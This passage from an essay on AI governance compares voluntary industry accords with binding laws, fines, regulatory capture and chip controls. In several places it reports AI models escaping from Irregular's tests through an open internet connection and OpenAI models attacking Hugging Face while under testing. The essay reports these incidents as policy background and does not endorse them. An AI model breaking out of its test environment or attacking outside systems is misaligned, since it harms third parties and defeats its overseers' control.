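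The calls for pacing came closer to being simultaneous, but endorsing a slowdown is much easier than slowing down. The commitment to outside evaluators could matter more because, if the companies let them share enough, evaluators could reveal the hidden progress that undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. However, evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI would learn nothing about progress at a company that refused to take part.

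### The White House Accord

The most recent joint promise is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of Musk's company SpaceX. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the text, which describes four layers of control:

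1. The company monitors its models during training and use, looking for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company acts on them.

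Companies that followed these steps carefully would be better protected against several of the failures of 2026. For example, an internal team assigned to check the controls might have found the open internet connection in Irregular's tests sooner. The accord also calls for more outside checking than the original Responsible Care programme did.

The accord imposes no penalties and puts no federal agency in charge of supervising compliance, according to National Law Review, though Trump called it "morally binding". It has no rules on who qualifies as an independent auditor, what the auditor must test or what the board committee must do about a serious problem. Companies do not have to publish the results. A company could therefore choose a lenient auditor and keep any critical report private without breaking the accord.

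According to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, some of the companies were already taking some of the accord's steps in some form, or had promised to. Where that is true, signing required no extra effort. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, told AP that reducing the harm from AI would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Gan also expects the accord to do little to slow that race.

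The accord became more specific on 3 December, when officials met the companies and announced a timetable. Reuters reported these dates from the White House's statement:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do | Strength of the promise |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an outside auditor | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how they will introduce technical controls on their models | Agreed |
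| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | Committed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | "Will aim to" |

The technical controls do not yet have a deadline of their own. The White House statement calls only for "a roadmap and timeline" by the end of December, as quoted in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. A company could also meet that deadline by hiring an auditor on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything.

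Even so, the dates are an improvement, since the 2023 commitments had none. In January, journalists can ask each company who its auditor is, and a company that cannot answer will be embarrassed in front of its rivals and the government. Embarrassment was an effective part of INPO's system, although INPO's members also risked losing their insurance.

The accord's other limitation is its membership. Microsoft and Amazon, which both promised safety frameworks at Seoul, did not sign, although Zuckerberg welcomed a commitment from "every major American lab" the day after the signing. Mistral and the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai did not sign either. Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai all publish weights, and Moonshot's best model was only about three months behind the closed frontier in early December. Even if all six signatories hired excellent auditors by the end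 of the year, those auditors would have no access to Moonshot's next model before its weights were public.

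## Whether binding rules ask less of the actors

Binding rules also depend on demanding assumptions. A law could require Moonshot to let auditors examine its next model, but only if a government with power over Moonshot passed and enforced it. Showing that market-led governance needs a great deal to go right is therefore not enough to favor binding rules, which might need just as much.

| | Market-led governance | Binding rules |
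|---|---|---|
| What firms must do | Nearly all must do more than their own interest requires | Follow their own interest, which now includes avoiding penalties |
| Who must notice bad conduct | Customers, insurers and auditors | A competent regulator |
| What must deter it | Lost sales and higher premiums | Fines, court orders or exclusion from a market |
| Whom the system must reach | Every firm that could cause the harm | The same firms, including those abroad |

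Binding rules differ from voluntary codes mainly in that they don't require firms to do more than their self-interest supports. A selfish firm will obey a law if it stands to lose more than it gains by breaking it. But the law still has to cover every relevant firm. If a single developer is enough to cause a harm, one outside the law can cause it as easily as one that ignores a voluntary code.

Law, like market-led governance, can be unlikely to succeed because it needs several things to go right at once. Suppose a law needs a sensible standard, a good chance of detecting violations, large enough penalties and sufficient reach, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of being in place. The chance of having all four is 41 per cent, only slightly higher than the 35 per cent chance that ten developers all over-perform. However, a government can deliberately improve its odds by hiring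 inspectors or raising fines, whereas nobody can order a company to be conscientious. A law also leaves careful firms free to do more than it requires.

### When a penalty is large enough

Suppose a developer would gain 20 million dollars by skipping two weeks of required tests. Call this gain $G$. If a regulator catches the developer with probability $q$ and then imposes a penalty $F$, a developer that considers only its finances complies if

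$$qF > G.$$

A regulator that catches one offender in ten needs a penalty of more than 200 million. If it catches one in four, anything above 80 million is enough. This is a more modest requirement than collective over-performance because the regulator doesn't have to catch every offender. But it must be able to recognise inadequate tests and win in court against a company with far more money. The expected penalty must also exceed the gain from hurrying when that gain is largest, such as when a rival is about to release a better model.

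Legal limits on fines can make the condition impossible to meet. California's SB 53, which regulates frontier developers, allows fines of up to 1 million dollars per violation, and New York's RAISE Act allows up to 3 million dollars for a repeat violation. The European Union can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The next table shows the share of offenders that a regulator would have to catch if each offence counted as one violation.

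| Largest fine | Developer gains 20 million dollars | Developer gains 500 million dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million dollars | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |
| 3 million dollars | Even 100% is not enough | Even 100% is not enough |
| 3% of a turnover of 50 billion dollars | 1.3% | 33% |

Even the European fine may not deter a developer that expects to win everything. Suppose it thinks that skipping the tests would raise its chance of winning a trillion-dollar prize by one percentage point. The expected gain is 10 billion dollars, so a fine of 1.5 billion would not deter it even if it were certain to pay. Leicht objects to relying on liability because such a developer may not expect the courts to matter once it has won, and the same objection applies to fines.

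A regulator can avoid this problem if it can block a release until the developer has completed the tests, because skipping them then gains the developer nothing. But control over releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which happened while OpenAI was testing two models, one of them unreleased.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over that attack. He claimed that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous (L.A. Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*).

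*California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026) reports that the state wants 2,500 dollars per violation. Bonta counts 80 known incidents. If each counted as one violation, the total would be 200,000 dollars, though courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger sums. The state also wants OpenAI to change the practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026).

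Taking away a company's profits is less of a deterrent than it sounds. The total penalty becomes $F + G$, so a firm complies if

$$q > \frac{G}{F+G}.$$

If offenders who are caught lose their gain of 20 million and pay a fine of 1 million, the state would have to catch more than 95 per cent of offenders to make breaking the rules unprofitable on average. A court order to change OpenAI's practices could therefore achieve more than financial penalties.

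Penalties also deter deliberate choices better than they prevent mistakes. None of the four developers whose models escaped from Irregular's tests is known to have left the internet connection open on purpose. The threat of a fine might have made them check the connection sooner, but some lapses would still happen under any law.

### Whose interests a regulator serves

The discussion so far has assumed that the regulator is trying to protect the public. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, which economists call regulatory capture. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers 5 dollars and earns each of five companies 100 million dollars. Every company would gladly spend millions to get the rule, but few customers would spend an afternoon opposing it. Stigler found that in the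 early 1930s American states tended to set stricter weight limits for lorries where lorries threatened railways more and fewer farmers used them.

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how rules that serve private interests can attract sincere support. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday alcohol sales on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, did more business when the shops closed. In AI, safety campaigners would be the Baptists and the largest developers might be the bootleggers.

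A large company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs more. Compliance costs can have this effect because small companies find them hardest to absorb.

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. In 2026, as developers called for national rules and a slower pace, critics again argued that safety rules would protect incumbents. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) had already warned that if developers needed a licence to build frontier models, newcomers would find it harder to compete and the licensing board would become a target for capture.

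The clearest evidence of industry influence on AI law is of companies seeking weaker rules. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that California weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies. Companies that want rules to burden their competitors are also trying to use the law for their own benefit, but the result for the public is too little competition rather than too little safety.

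Governments and companies also draw on the same small group of experts. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, advises California on how to carry out SB 53. One of its thirteen writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under the law. Dean Ball, who proposed the private certification scheme and advised on the Carnegie study, now works for OpenAI. These moves don't show that anyone gave biased advice, but they do show that a regulator may struggle to find experts who have never worked for a developer and don't hope to.

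Companies can also want regulation for the respectable reason that a common rule removes the penalty for being careful, as the models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues and of Gan both suggest. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes the company as wanting the state to "expand safeguards".

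A company may ask for binding rules either to escape a race or to protect itself from competition, so the details of a proposed rule are better evidence of its motive than its support for the rule. A company that wants to escape a race should ask for limits that bind its closest rivals, with inspectors to check compliance. One that wants protection should prefer paperwork that costs every company the same amount, because small companies can least afford it. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue, so it does little to keep out small competitors. But exempting smaller developers from those duties leaves a gap, since a company with 400 million dollars in revenue might also train a dangerous model. When lawmakers narrow a rule to avoid favouring large firms, they make it easier for the least safe developer to fall outside it.

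### A weak rule that makes AI less safe

An honest regulator can still do harm by setting a weak rule for the wrong actor. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, that adapts it for customers. The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The developer then invests in the AI's performance and safety, the specialist adds to each, and the two companies share the revenue.

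In the basic example, revenue equals the product's performance plus its safety, and the two companies split it equally. Each company's cost is the square of the performance it adds plus the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, each adds 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product therefore has a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose the regulator forbids the specialist from selling anything with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now stop its own safety work and leave the specialist to provide the full 0.4. The developer's share of revenue falls by 0.05, while its costs fall by about 0.06, so it is better off. The specialist has no reason to go beyond 0.4, so the product becomes less safe than it was without the rule.

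Without the rule, the developer would not have tried this. The specialist would have added only its usual 0.25, and the developer would have lost 0.125 in revenue to save the same 0.06. The same arithmetic gives these results for other rules:

| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Safety of the product | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
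| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0.7 for the specialist | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Rules for the specialist backfire here if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5. A higher minimum makes the product safer but shifts the work to the specialist, which would leave the market if it had to do more than 0.75 alone. Laufer and colleagues prove that if costs are quadratic and both companies would invest in both safety and performance without regulation, there is always some weak rule that backfires in their model. They also find that a rule that applies only to the developer does not backfire.

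The last row supports the idea that companies may sincerely want regulation. The developer and the specialist both earn more than they would without a rule, and the product is twice as safe. A promise alone could not achieve this, because once the developer had done its 0.5, the specialist would gain by adding 0.25 instead of the 0.5 it had promised. With the rule, the developer can rely on the specialist to add the full 0.5.

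The model has one developer, no competitors, and strict penalties for anyone who breaks the rule. Its companies can only add safety, although in reality further training can weaken an AI model's safeguards. Laufer and colleagues do not estimate how often real rules backfire. Their result is a reason to give developers their own duties instead of relying entirely on the businesses that use their models. The EU is doing this. Its duties for general-purpose models already apply, while most of its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment will not apply until December 2027, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

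### The laws so far

| Law | Whom it covers | Who escapes some or all of it | Enforcement by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Anyone who supplies such a model in the EU, wherever they are based | Developers that stay out of the EU, and some research | Requests for information |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations, with extra duties above 500 million dollars in revenue | Developers of smaller models, and smaller companies in part | A public allegation, but no known fine |
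| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Smaller developers | None, because it takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Smaller developers | No known case |

In the European Union, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data since August 2025. Providers of the most capable models have further duties, including testing by outside experts and reporting serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, fining companies and restricting access to the market. Restricting access takes away what a company would gain by breaking a rule.

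The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that on 6 November the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from tests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. $q$ is therefore low for any incident that neither the developer nor a journalist discovers.

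The Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, as reported in Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*. The law has exceptions for research, but the sources thought the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risks. An investigation could worsen relations with the United States, since Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies. Fear of a trade dispute could lower the chance of a penalty as much as a shortage of inspectors would. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that campaigners are urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

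California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to disclose how they manage risk and to report serious incidents. It does not set a technical standard that models must meet. Ziosi describes this approach as "trust but verify", because companies design their own precautions and the state checks their claims. The resulting evidence is supposed to help legislators write better rules later.

A company can break SB 53 by failing to follow its own published framework. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of doing this when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. This rule makes previously voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less.

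California's main law on AI catastrophes defines them to include incidents that cause more than a billion dollars of damage or kill or seriously injure around 50 people or more, according to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The best-known AI safety failure of 2026 was the attack on Hugging Face. California said the attack did not meet the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Bonta's suit relies on public nuisance and unfair competition, legal claims much older than modern AI.

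*Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) reports that two days after Bonta sued, the state published recommendations for new legislation, including safety and security standards and continuing oversight of developers. If legislators adopt them, California would move from checking what companies disclose to checking whether the companies are safe enough.

New York and Illinois both followed California's general approach. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish their safety protocols and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which should raise the chance of detection because auditors examine a company even when nothing has visibly gone wrong. The audits' value will depend on how independent the auditors are of the developers they examine, a problem that California's SB 813 tries to address for voluntary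 audits. A yearly audit may also come after a developer has released several new models.

Other states are acting without special AI laws. A group of 15 demanded answers from OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. But the federal government could override the states. Congress rejected one proposal to ban state regulation of AI, and California Attorney General Bonta was opposing further attempts in late 2025, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*.

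### Controlling chips instead of companies

To enforce laws aimed at developers, a government has to find every developer that matters. It could instead control the chips that all of them need. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations, the threshold in SB 53, would take about 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips three months if they ran at 40 per cent of their top speed. They would use as much electricity as more than 30,000 American homes, so a developer could not easily hide them.

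A government could require chip makers and cloud companies to report large purchases and refuse customers that lack permission for large training runs. The researcher Yonadav Shavit has proposed a more technical check, in which chips occasionally save a record of the model they are training, and inspectors compare these records with the developer's account. Such a system would need cooperation from a few large suppliers, which are easier for a regulator to watch than every company that might train a model.

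Howard objects that every maker of suitable chips would have to take part, because anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring would buy from one that did not. Control over chips therefore still depends on every actor complying, although fewer actors are involved. Howard also argues that people could train models together over the internet on ordinary gaming computers, and that preventing this would mean monitoring personal machines. Howard admits that such a project would be difficult to organise, so for now this is more of a problem for small models than for frontier models.

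Falling costs are a more serious difficulty. Ball expects the cost of a given capability to fall tenfold each year. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a model that needs 32,000 chips today would need 3,200 next year and 320 the year after. A regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold until it was supervising ordinary businesses, or accept that its control over each capability was temporary. It also could not recall published weights by limiting training.

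Howard's main concern is that licensing would concentrate power. It would reserve full access to very capable models for a few companies and the officials who approved them, giving them a large advantage over everyone who could use only a restricted service. Howard concludes that governments should regulate how people use AI and leave its development alone, since a model that nobody uses cannot hurt anyone. The events of 2026 weaken this conclusion, because models harmed outsiders while developers were still testing them, before a rule about customers' use could have helped. The concern about concentrated power remains a reason to give courts and legislators a way to overrule whoever controls the chips.

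Foreign developers are the other obstacle. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, with changing exceptions, yet Moonshot remains only months behind the best closed models. These restrictions aim to limit China's capabilities and do not require anyone to meet a safety standard, so their record is little evidence of how an agreed system of monitoring would work. Such a system would need at least the American and Chinese governments to accept inspection of their largest data centres. Very few actors would have to cooperate, but they would have no regulator above them, and each would have to trust the inspectors' reports on the other.
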